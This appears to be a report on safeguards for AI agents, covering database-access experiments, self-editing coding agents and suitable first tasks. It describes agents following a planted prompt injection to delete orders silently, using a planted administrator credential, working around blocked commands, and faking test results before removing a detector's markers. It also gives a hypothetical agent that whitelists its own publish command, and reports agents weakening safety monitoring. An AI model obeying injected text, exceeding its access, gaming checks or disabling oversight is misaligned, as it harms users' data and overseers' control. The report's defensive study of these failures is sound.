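Backups produced the clearest result. Without preparation, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup, no mistakes caused permanent loss. This mainly confirms that the vendors' backup procedures work. The researchers made each backup just after loading the data, so, unlike on a live system, there were no later orders to lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

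The default protections differed in only one case. If a script opens a transaction, drops a table and then cancels the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restore the table, but MySQL and MariaDB make the drop permanent as soon as it runs.

The comparison between least privilege and the stronger filter had more mixed results. The table shows six of the nine classes of mistake. Each case is one mistake, made on one database, that caused permanent loss when nothing blocked it.

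| Mistake | Cases | Blocked by least privilege | Blocked by the stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables and similar objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguising a forbidden command | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The least-privilege login did badly against mass deletions and updates because it permits them. The filter's perfect score on updates is less impressive than it looks because the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. For example, they wrote a rule against updates that don't specify which rows to change, and a set of mistakes that broke that rule. Neither control could catch a clean-up command aimed at the wrong environment, because such a command is an ordinary deletion that the login allows.

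### Live agents on nine databases

In the second part, an agent worked on the shop's data through a simple harness. The agent ran on one of six small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth has 35 billion but uses about 3 billion at a time. The agent could run database commands, list the database's contents and file a report. The trials totaled 9,468 across nine databases, including several that don't use tables, such as MongoDB and Valkey.

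The tasks sound like ordinary requests, such as freeing disk space, clearing junk out of staging, or counting cancelled orders during a code freeze. The main comparison used 12 tasks in three wordings each, and four of the models attempted every version three times, for a total of 12 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 trials for each database and login. None of these trials had the minimum backup.

| Database | Any protected data lost, default login | Any protected data lost, least privilege | Original records lost, default login | Original records lost, least privilege |
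|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | not tested | about 6% | not tested |

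With the default login, permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents destroyed data in 14% of Cassandra trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before dropping or emptying a table, and the snapshots restored everything. Valkey's figure was high largely because the researchers put production data in the area where every connection starts, so an agent that forgot to switch to staging wiped production instead.

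The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. These made up 215 of the 392 losses with the default login. In most of those trials, the user had told the agent to remove everything except a list of named tables, and the spare copy wasn't on the list. Losing a backup matters, but an agent that follows such an instruction isn't really out of control.

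Excluding those trials, the least-privilege logins helped only where they blocked the command that did the damage. On Valkey they blocked the commands that wipe a whole area, and on Kafka they blocked deletion of records and topics (Kafka's named streams of messages). Losses of original records fell to zero on both systems but barely changed on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse.

One reason is that the agents switched to other commands when some were blocked. In the disk-space task, the least-privilege login on PostgreSQL and MySQL blocked commands to drop or empty a table. The agent then removed rows from the same table with `DELETE`, which the login allowed, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

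Prompt injection also led the agent to delete records. One task was to summarize the five newest support notes, and the researchers had planted a note with instructions for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first and not mention it. On PostgreSQL, the agent read the note in 51 of 72 trials and carried out the deletion in 22, 11 under each login. These deletions accounted for about half of the original records lost on that database.

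The least-privilege login made no difference because vendors design it for ordinary applications, which need to delete rows, and the server had no information about where the instruction came from. Summarising notes requires no deletions, so a role with only `SELECT` would have let the agent do the task and blocked the planted request.

During the code freeze, by contrast, no agent wrote anything in 612 trials. The agent had little reason to, because the user wanted only a count and had said not to change anything. The Replit replay was harder because the agent had a bug to fix.

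In 24 of the 4,032 main trials with a least-privilege login, agents used an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted in the data. The agents' reports were also unreliable for guiding repairs. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns.

With the least-privilege logins, the models' success on four simple tasks fell by at most 9 percentage points, and the drop could be due to chance. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, though, the models completed only 8% to 26% of those tasks even with the default login, so any drop there would have been hard to detect.

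### What the database study cannot show

The study did not test read-only access. Its least-privilege logins all allowed changes to data, and all but Kafka's also allowed deletion. SQLite can open a database in read-only mode, but the researchers didn't try that. They found that vendor-recommended permissions still allowed many deletions, which is a reason to use a stricter login and doesn't show that stricter logins fail.

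The models were small. On the four databases that use SQL, the standard query language, they followed the planted note in 35% to 48% of the trials in which they read it. Larger models resist such text better. In ROGUE-AI's replays involving untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 0 of 138 sessions, GPT-5.6-luna in 7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. A company using a strong commercial model should expect fewer deletions caused by injected text than Kaya and colleagues observed, at least until an attacker adapts the text to that model.

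The researchers added several important analyses after seeing their first results, including the separate count of original records and the recovery tests, run seconds after each mistake, that gave Cassandra its score of zero. The 432 trials in each cell are less informative than they look because they come from only 12 tasks, and repeated attempts at the same version usually ended the same way. When the researchers analyzed the results by whole task and corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the changes in original-record loss was statistically significant.

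The team makes LibreDB Studio, a database tool whose agent interface has a read-only mode, and also sells a commercial product. It disclosed this in advance and published its code and records, so others can check the counts. The results omit a planned human check of the scoring because the team hadn't documented it well enough.

### What a direct test would need

The failure rates in these experiments can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. Some of the failures would remain possible for an agent with read-only access.

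| Study | What counts as a failure | How a read-only agent could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | An unauthorised change, or an unauthorised read of a sensitive location | By reading passwords |
| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | The same, plus files added or deleted without a request | By reading passwords |
| Hu and colleagues | An unsafe action, a recommendation of one, or a harmful final state | By leaking data or giving dangerous advice |
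| Wang and colleagues | The harm described in the incident report | By disclosing data, in incidents of that kind |
| Parkinson and colleagues | Use of a more powerful tool than necessary | By choosing a tool that reads too much |
| Kaya and colleagues | Permanent loss of protected data | By finding a stronger credential or a function that writes |

The studies also differ on how much the choice of model matters. Model choice explained 2% of the variation in ROGUE-AI, but in the database study, permanent loss with the default login ranged from 3.0% for one small model to 16.8% for another, about as wide a range as between databases. A company therefore can't assume that changing the model will have little effect or that it will be a sufficient safeguard.

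A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks under at least three logins: an administrator's, one that can change rows, and one that can only read. The useful measurements are the harms that remain when access is restricted and the work that the agent can no longer finish. Comparing direct deletions would add little, because a correctly configured read-only login makes them impossible. Kaya and colleagues planned to count leaks of protected records, the main danger of read access, but never built the scoring, so even their large data set has no figure for them.

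The test would also need people, because the damage from a read-only agent's bad advice depends on whether an engineer checks it before acting. Researchers could give some engineers sound recommendations and others subtly wrong ones, then record which ones the engineers approve and how long the repair takes. The simulated user in ROGUE-AI can't show whether engineers would catch bad advice, since it never approved anything that the task didn't require.

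The tasks should include ordinary work as well as traps. A company could draw the ordinary tasks at random from its past support requests and run them on a copy of its systems, using the commercial agent it intends to deploy. For the traps, ROGUE-AI's matched controls would separate harm caused by the hazard from harm the agent would have caused anyway.

It takes many tasks to show that a failure is rare. If an agent leaks nothing in n independent trials, its true leak rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below 1% therefore requires about 300 trials without a leak. These would have to be 300 different tasks, because running 12 tasks 25 times each mostly measures the same 12 situations.

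## Evidence on agents that change their own code

Three hundred trials without a leak would be evidence about the version of the agent the company tested. If the agent then rewrote its own instructions or harness, the company would be running a program it had never tested. This is one reason to restrict an agent's changes to itself separately from its changes to production data.

### Why self-modification is a separate risk

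Suppose the online shop gives its agent write access to the checkout page's code folder so that it can repair the page. The folder also contains a settings file listing the commands the harness runs without approval. The command that publishes the site isn't on the list, so the harness prompts an engineer for approval each time. After several interruptions, a user tells the agent to stop asking so many questions. The agent adds the command to the list, and from then on the harness publishes the site without a prompt.

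The agent has removed the approval step without changing an order or a payment, and the database's logs would show nothing unusual. A limit restricts an agent only if the agent can't edit the limit or the software that enforces it.

Self-modification is most dangerous where the harness itself enforces the limits on the agent. Adding a deletion command to the list of allowed commands achieves nothing if the agent's database role permits only reading. But if the harness holds a credential for publishing the site and the list was the only obstacle, adding a publish command lets the agent publish.

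A change to the settings also outlasts the session. Suppose the command was added because of an instruction in a customer's delivery note. The harness discards the note when the conversation ends, but the new line stays in the file, and restoring the orders database from a backup wouldn't remove it. If the engineers share the file through their code repository, their colleagues' agents get the weaker limits too.

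This weakens Meta's Rule of Two, which counts an agent's risky properties one session at a time. An agent could read untrusted text and edit the settings file in one session, then work on sensitive systems without reading any untrusted text in the next. Both sessions would satisfy the rule, even though the settings file carried an instruction from the untrusted text into the second session.

Test results for one version of an agent don't carry over to the next, which may behave differently. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proposes linking every run to a fixed, released configuration. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that revises its own components as it works and can link each evaluation record to the version that ran. A company can use such records to see which version passed. But an agent that changed itself every day would need 300 new leak trials a day, unless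 the company could show that a particular change didn't affect leaks.

Some products protect the settings file directly. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which locks an agent's file restrictions when it creates the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs. The agent can't alter its configuration folder, and NemoClaw verifies the folder with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. NVIDIA says even an agent following a planted instruction can't relax its own policy. This is a vendor's description of its own product, not a test, but the design would block the edit in the shop example.

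### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests.

They began with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so the system could improve only the software around it. Each round had five steps:

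1. The program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analysed the logs of its own tests and proposed a new feature.
3. It wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it did well.
5. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

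The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a tool that overwrote whole files with one that could change a single passage, and making the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

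Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Results were worse when the researchers removed the archive of earlier agents and always built on the latest working version. The method therefore depends on creating inferior agents and keeping them for a while, which is acceptable in a laboratory but would be a poor way to update an agent on a live system.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits and limited network access. They recorded each change and deployed none of the agents. The agents couldn't edit the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. The gains therefore came from agents that edited their own code under limits they couldn't change.

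### Faked test results and missing markers

In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the agent's context. The agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

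The researchers then tried to fix the problem with the self-editing loop. They had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, with higher scores for inventing less and using real tools more.

One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector no longer worked.

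The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, having found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's own main file. Moving that code somewhere the agent couldn't edit would have prevented this failure.

The agent may not have been trying to cheat. The comments in its edit describe a switch to a more structured log format, which could have disabled the detector by accident. The loop ranks agents by score, so it would favour the edit in either case.

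According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the edit quickly because they had a complete history of changes. They report such edits in "some cases" without giving a rate, and the model dates from 2024, so the experiment shows that a self-editing agent can disable a check on itself, but not how often current agents would. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

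### Later self-editing systems

In the original system, people wrote the procedure that turned test logs into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too, so an agent could change how it improves itself. The median score over five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as in the original system.

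The new design helped more on tasks outside programming. In a test of predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, it reached 71% accuracy, compared with 0% when the improvement procedure stayed fixed. That comparison overstates the gain, because the first agent couldn't produce answers in the required format. A version of the original system that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 71%.

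A better test of the editable procedure was to use it on a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Fifty rounds with the original procedure produced no improvement, while a procedure that had evolved on paper review and robotics raised the score by 62 percentage points. The evolved agents had learned to record their scores and keep notes on which changes had failed. In one note, an agent recorded that a new agent accepted 94% of papers and had become less accurate, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version.

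In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues didn't let the hyperagents change how the program tested and selected them. They say this made the experiments safer and more stable. They also withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the tests used during the search.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that searches for better coding agents without benchmark testing. In each round, ELITE makes seven separate edits to the same parent agent. It then reads the resulting code and combines the changes that seem compatible. Fixed checks confirm that the new agent runs, has the required parts and changed only permitted files.

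They also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems used the SWE-bench Pro results to guide their search, but none of the systems had access to results from the other two benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
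|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE without its fixed checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The two older systems gained about 27 points on the benchmark used to guide their changes and almost nothing on the other two. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, they gained between 0 and 8 points on those other benchmarks. But in the 2025 experiment, an agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored twice as high on Polyglot as the starting agent. That starting agent was much weaker, so general improvements may have been easier to find.

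The rerun suggests that the older systems overfitted: they adapted to particular tasks instead of getting better at programming in general. But ELITE also improved most on SWE-bench Pro, without access to any results from it, so the starting agent may have had more room to improve there. Either way, a company should test a self-edited agent on tasks that were not used in the editing.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for some restriction. Without the fixed checks, self-editing made the agent worse than it was at the start. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the checks rejected seven of 48 trial edits. Six were false alarms, and the seventh had changed a file outside the permitted area. The checks also rejected two of seven combined versions for breaking rules about the order or number of tool calls.

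Passing the checks didn't guarantee an improvement. In the same run, performance fell twice over five accepted updates, although it ended well above where it began. Because the checks tested whether an agent worked, they could also miss an agent that still worked after weakening its own limits.

Self-editing can still help when the model is strong. In one run with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised the score of an established agent, mini-swe-agent, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 6 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks.

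Other systems test less to save time or money. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) replaces most tests with a model that compares pairs of proposed changes. When Ren and colleagues tried a similar selection method on ELITE's edits, the resulting agent did well on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 64% to 46% on Polyglot. This was a single run, but it is a reason for caution about approving changes based on the code alone. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. A company using such an agent would have little chance to test a change before the agent relied on it.

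Agents may be able to get much of the benefit without changing their harness. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) keeps the agents simple and stores their lessons in a shared knowledge base. Among the methods the paper compares using Anthropic's Haiku models, this approach solved the most tasks on four benchmarks, at the lowest reported cost. The agents' permissions and approval steps can stay as they are, but a false or planted lesson could affect every agent that reads it.

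Most of these projects prevent the agent from changing how it is evaluated. *Eureka* (2026), a design for scientific research agents, forbids changes to the main task definition, the acceptance rules and the sealed evaluator. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) keeps the evaluator and resource limits fixed and checks that edits stay within permitted areas. Ren and colleagues cite an exception, a system that changes its evaluation criteria during the search. These restrictions are only modest evidence about safety, because researchers need a fixed test anyway to compare versions.

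### Official rules on privileges and logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want to bar agents from modifying their own privileges. They are less strict about delegation, in which an agent passes some of its authority to another agent. An agent may delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies also say that a system's designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval. The shop's agent broke that rule when it added the publishing command to its list.

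The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. A company should interpret these rules broadly, as the missing markers show. That agent didn't have to alter an existing log, because it could change the code that produced the next one. The company therefore has to protect the logging code as well as the stored records, preferably by running that code outside the agent's environment.

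The danger also exists outside laboratory experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after interpreting routine instructions as permission to do so.

### How attestation works

Security engineers use the term attestation for the proof of unmodified code that the agencies want from agents. The agencies don't prescribe a method, but a typical one would work like this at the shop:

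1. Engineers review a release of the agent and record its hash. Changing even one character of the code would produce a different hash.
2. When the agent starts, a trusted component that it can't alter, such as a security chip working with the startup software, computes the hash of the code it is about to load.
3. The agent asks for a database credential. The service that issues credentials replies with a random number that it has never used before.
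4. The trusted component signs the hash and the random number with a private key that the agent can't read.
5. The service checks the signature and the number, then compares the hash with its list of approved releases. It issues the credential only if everything matches.

The signature shows that the hash came from the trusted component. The random number stops the agent from reusing a proof it obtained before changing its code. An agent that computed its own hash could report the approved one instead, so a component outside the agent has to compute it.

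The startup check will catch the edited list of commands only if the hash covers the settings file as well as the program. The hash then won't match at the next start, and the agent won't get its credential. The check also misses changes made after startup, so the shop could repeat it before important actions or make the hashed files read-only while the agent runs.

Attestation can't show that the approved code is safe. A release with a faulty command filter will pass every time if the engineers approve it. An agent's memory also can't match a fixed hash, because its notes change with each session. A shop that rents its model from another company can measure its own harness but not the model on the provider's computers.

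### A procedure for permitted changes

Attestation can enforce a complete ban on changes, but it can also support controlled updates, because engineers can add a new release to the approved list. They then need a procedure for deciding which changes to accept. Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes that every change to a harness should carry a contract with six parts. Suppose the shop's agent wants to search the delivery-error log without asking each time:

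| Part of the contract | Possible entry at the shop |
|---|---|
| Component to change | The list of commands that run without approval |
| Problem to fix | The harness asks before every search of the delivery-error log |
| Expected improvement | Fewer interruptions while the agent looks for faults |
| What must stay the same | Every command that changes data still needs approval |
| Test that could prove the change wrong | Try 50 commands that change data, worded in different ways, and see whether any runs without approval |
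| When to undo it | As soon as any such command runs without approval |

Before the agent's proposed change takes effect, the system tests it, reviews the evidence, and records where it came from and what depends on it. A component starts as experimental and can become validated, trusted and finally canonical, or the system can retire it as deprecated.

This is a conceptual proposal. Garralda-Barrio describes a reference implementation but reports no benchmark results and doesn't claim that the implementation validates the idea. The framework allows changes to evaluators and benchmarks, and lets specialised agents take part in reviews. If an agent writes both a change and the test for it, a weak test could let a bad change through. Garralda-Barrio recognises that a flawed evaluator can reward the wrong behaviour, but leaves the problem to future work.

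*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), on which the proposal builds, is stricter about who approves changes. It recommends testing changes in a sandbox against a fixed set of tests, and requiring a person to approve any change to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the rules on human review before it takes effect. The shop's new command list would need a person's approval under this rule, even if it passed all 50 tests.

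Undoing a change has received less attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, estimates that 27 of them deal with rollback and 88 with auditing. Restoring the old settings doesn't reverse what the agent did under the new ones. If the shop's agent published the wrong prices, someone would still have to correct them and perhaps refund customers.

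### What a ban can cover

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so some of those contributions probably changed the harness that Claude itself runs in. The figure doesn't show who approved the code or how much of it affected permissions or monitoring.

For such a company, a ban on agents writing any code for agents would be very expensive. It would also target the wrong step, because a proposed change does nothing to a running agent until someone accepts and deploys it. A ban could cover less:

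| What the agent may not do | What it can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write any code for an agent | Work on other software | The company loses most of the benefit of self-editing |
| Approve or deploy any change to an agent | Draft changes to every part | People must review many routine changes and may stop reading them carefully |
| Approve or deploy changes to the parts that constrain it | Draft changes to every part, and release tested improvements to the rest | Someone has to identify the constraining parts correctly |

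The experiments support the narrowest ban, at least for companies that can test each new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through better editing tools and ways of working, and the hyperagents improved while their tests stayed fixed. Both made large gains without needing control over their own evaluation. A company that can't test each version would be safer with the second ban, which still lets its agents draft improvements under a propose-and-apply split.

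The list of parts that constrain an agent has to include its permissions, the approval step, the logging code, the tests and the system that deploys new versions. Engineers may first have to separate these parts from the rest of the agent's code, because they can share a file, as the markers did in the marker experiment. Add-ons are harder to cover, because a new tool can let an agent do more without changing any file that lists its permissions. Installing one should therefore count as a change of permissions.

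Human reviewers also have to catch changes that look harmless. A busy reviewer could easily have accepted the edit that removed the markers, because its comments described a new log format. An automatic test that ran one real tool and checked for its marker would have rejected the edit regardless of its comments. Reviewers need to see such test results alongside the code, just as Grigorev needed to see a list of what Terraform was about to delete.

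To save time, a company might have a second agent review the first one's changes. If both agents run on the same harness, the first could propose a change that also affects its reviewer. The reviewer should at least run on a separate, fixed version of the harness, and a person should still approve changes to the parts that constrain either agent.

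## Which tasks agents are given first

An agent can be useful without editing its own code or changing anything in production. A company that is new to agents can start with tasks that pass three tests:

1. The task needs no lasting change to production.
2. Someone can check the output cheaply.
3. A wrong answer costs little.

In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says a person should approve any action that changes a system's state or has a high impact. Agents should act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The paper suggests using AI to scan source code, reconstruct incidents from logs and alerts, and propose repairs for people to review, but it gives no measurements of how well AI does these tasks.

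How cheap a check has to be depends on how often the agent is right. If the agent is wrong, an engineer has spent time checking its answer and must still do the work. The agent therefore saves time on average only if

time to check < chance the agent is right × time to do the work by hand

For a job that takes an engineer an hour, an agent that is right three times in four saves time if checking its answer takes less than 45 minutes. If the agent is right one time in three, checking has to take less than 20 minutes. The formula assumes that the check catches every wrong answer, but some will get through, which is why the third test matters.

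| Task | What it can change | How someone checks the output | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing incidents from logs | Nothing | Look up the evidence the agent cites | A longer outage, or a harmful repair |
| Reviewing code | Comments on a proposed change | Compare each comment with the code | Wasted time, or a flaw that nobody else looks for |
| Writing and running tests | A code branch, and whatever the tests touch | Run them, then read what they assert | False confidence in faulty code |
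| Scanning source code | Nothing, unless the agent tries out the flaws | Reproduce each flaw | Hours spent on false alarms |
| Scanning a live system | Live data and the load on servers | Repeat the attack | Possibly an outage |
| Drafting patches | A code branch | Run tests and review the change | Little, until someone applies the patch |

### Diagnosing incidents

Log reading passes the first test most easily, although an agent that reads production data can still leak it. The evidence on the other two tests is mixed.

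In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on recordings of 90 faults in systems made of many small services. Each agent received the logs, measurements and other records from before and during the fault, and had to name the component responsible.

In one case, a web shop's shopping cart began to fail because the inventory service had no running copies behind its address. The inventory service logged no errors because no requests reached it. An agent that could only query the records counted failing calls and traced them to the cart, then searched the cart's logs and found that inventory was refusing its connections. It confirmed that requests to inventory had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none, and correctly identified the cause after 31 steps. A purpose-built diagnosis agent blamed the cart because its fixed procedure did not include reading the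 logs.

Across the 90 cases, simple agents that chose what to read, and single model calls over a prepared package of evidence, ranked the right component first 65% to 77% of the time, averaged over three mid-priced models. Purpose-built agents did so 16% to 53% of the time. The best run, with the stronger model GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88.9%. At that rate, checking the answer would save time on average, even if the check took most of the time needed to diagnose the problem by hand.

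Real incidents are often messier than the cases Bi and colleagues used. They excluded cases with several faults, cases where the system was already in trouble, and cases where the records held no evidence of the fault. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises organisations to test tools in their own environment, with noisy and incomplete data.

Answers also varied between runs. With the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same cases, at under a cent per case. An engineer could run such an agent three times and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the agent failed about 15% of the cases every time.

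Results were much worse on live databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 106 fault scenarios in running PostgreSQL databases, where an agent has to find the cause among thousands of measurements, business logs and other users' activity. Eight automated systems, including two built on GPT-5.5, diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of 848 runs. The two studies used different models and different kinds of fault, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much harder live diagnosis is. Still, success at naming a faulty service may not carry over to explaining a slow database.

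A correct diagnosis may still take a lot of work to check. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. An engineer would have to gather that evidence before acting. If the agent gives the exact log lines and queries behind its conclusion, the engineer can rerun the queries instead.

Models tend to guess when they lack access to the evidence. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models working from written incident reports often produced vague answers or plausible but made-up causes. One attributed a file-upload failure to a "backend service, API, or database", when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. This is an argument for giving a diagnosis agent read-only access to production instead of a summary.

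Figma, which makes design software, uses agents to investigate security alerts and check company systems. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026), the agents help engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. That figure comes from Figma itself and doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong.

### Reviewing code

An agent that reviews code reads a proposed change and comments on it. It needs permission to post comments but not to accept the change.

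Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight agents 265 past changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a security flaw or failed to remove one, and developers had merged it. The agents saw the change and the surrounding code but no hint of the flaw. Each agent found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and the top four were too close to separate statistically. Claude Opus 5.5, one of those four, took 1.4 minutes and cost about 44 cents per review.

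Finding most of the flaws that developers had let through is a strong result for such an inexpensive review. But a developer who read only the first comment from any of the top four agents would have caught about half of them. In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem.

One such flaw was in curl, a program for transferring data. A nine-line change left part of the program pointing at memory that another part would release. All eight agents commented on the file, but four wrongly said that the program never released the memory. A developer who believed them might have added code to release it, which could make the bug worse. A comment in the right place can therefore contain an error that takes expertise to notice.

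When an agent misses a flaw, the miss adds risk only if human reviewers take the lack of a warning as approval and check less carefully than before. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that the description attached to a change can bias a model's security review, so a clean report is especially weak evidence of safety when the change comes from a stranger.

Anthropic's security harness raised the share of flaws that Opus 5.5 found by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the typical cost. OpenAI's security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's share by 8.3 points, mostly because it returned no findings. A tool that reports fewer findings may also raise fewer false alarms, but the study didn't measure those.

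### Writing and running tests

To write tests, an agent needs write access to a code branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the product until someone merges it. Running the tests means executing code, which is how agents wiped the production records in the replay of the Replit incident. An agent should run tests on a machine that holds no production credentials and can't reach the live database.

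Agent-written tests can also hide faults. A model that reads faulty code may treat the fault as intended behavior and write a test that requires it. The test then passes, but will fail if someone later fixes the bug.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how buggy code misleads models that write tests, using 318 faulty Java methods and their repaired versions. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters. The faulty version treated them as different whenever the program stored them in different formats, and a model wrote a test that expected this incorrect result.

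The researchers ran every test on both versions. A test that passed only on the faulty version confirmed the bug as correct behavior, and one that passed only on the repaired version exposed the bug. The table gives averages over 11 models from 2025, two of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| What the model read | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
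|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Only a description of what the code should do | 2.69% | 4.50% |

The models wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that exposed it when they worked from faulty code. Most of the other tests either passed on both the faulty and repaired code or failed on both. Better models would not obviously fix this, because those that wrote the most useful tests from repaired code also tended to confirm the most bugs when working from faulty code.

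The last row shows a partial remedy. The model first describes the method's purpose, then writes tests from that description without seeing the code. This raised the number of methods with at least one bug-exposing test from about 45 to 73. Showing the model both the description and the code removed most of the gain. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do better, but this approach requires only one extra model call.

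*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the AI because the model received extra context from the project and the human tests were general-purpose. The result supports using agents to write a test for a newly found bug, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about whether agents will find unknown bugs.

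Companies often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code is a weak indicator of whether tests will detect the fault. A test can run a faulty line and then assert that the wrong output is correct. Checking agent-written tests therefore requires reading their assertions, which takes longer than checking a coverage percentage.

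### Scanning source code for flaws

A scan covers a whole body of code instead of one change, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them. Suppose the online shop's software has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a real security flaw. A scanner catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions:

- real flaws reported: 90% of 20 = 18
- false reports: 2% of 9,980 = about 200
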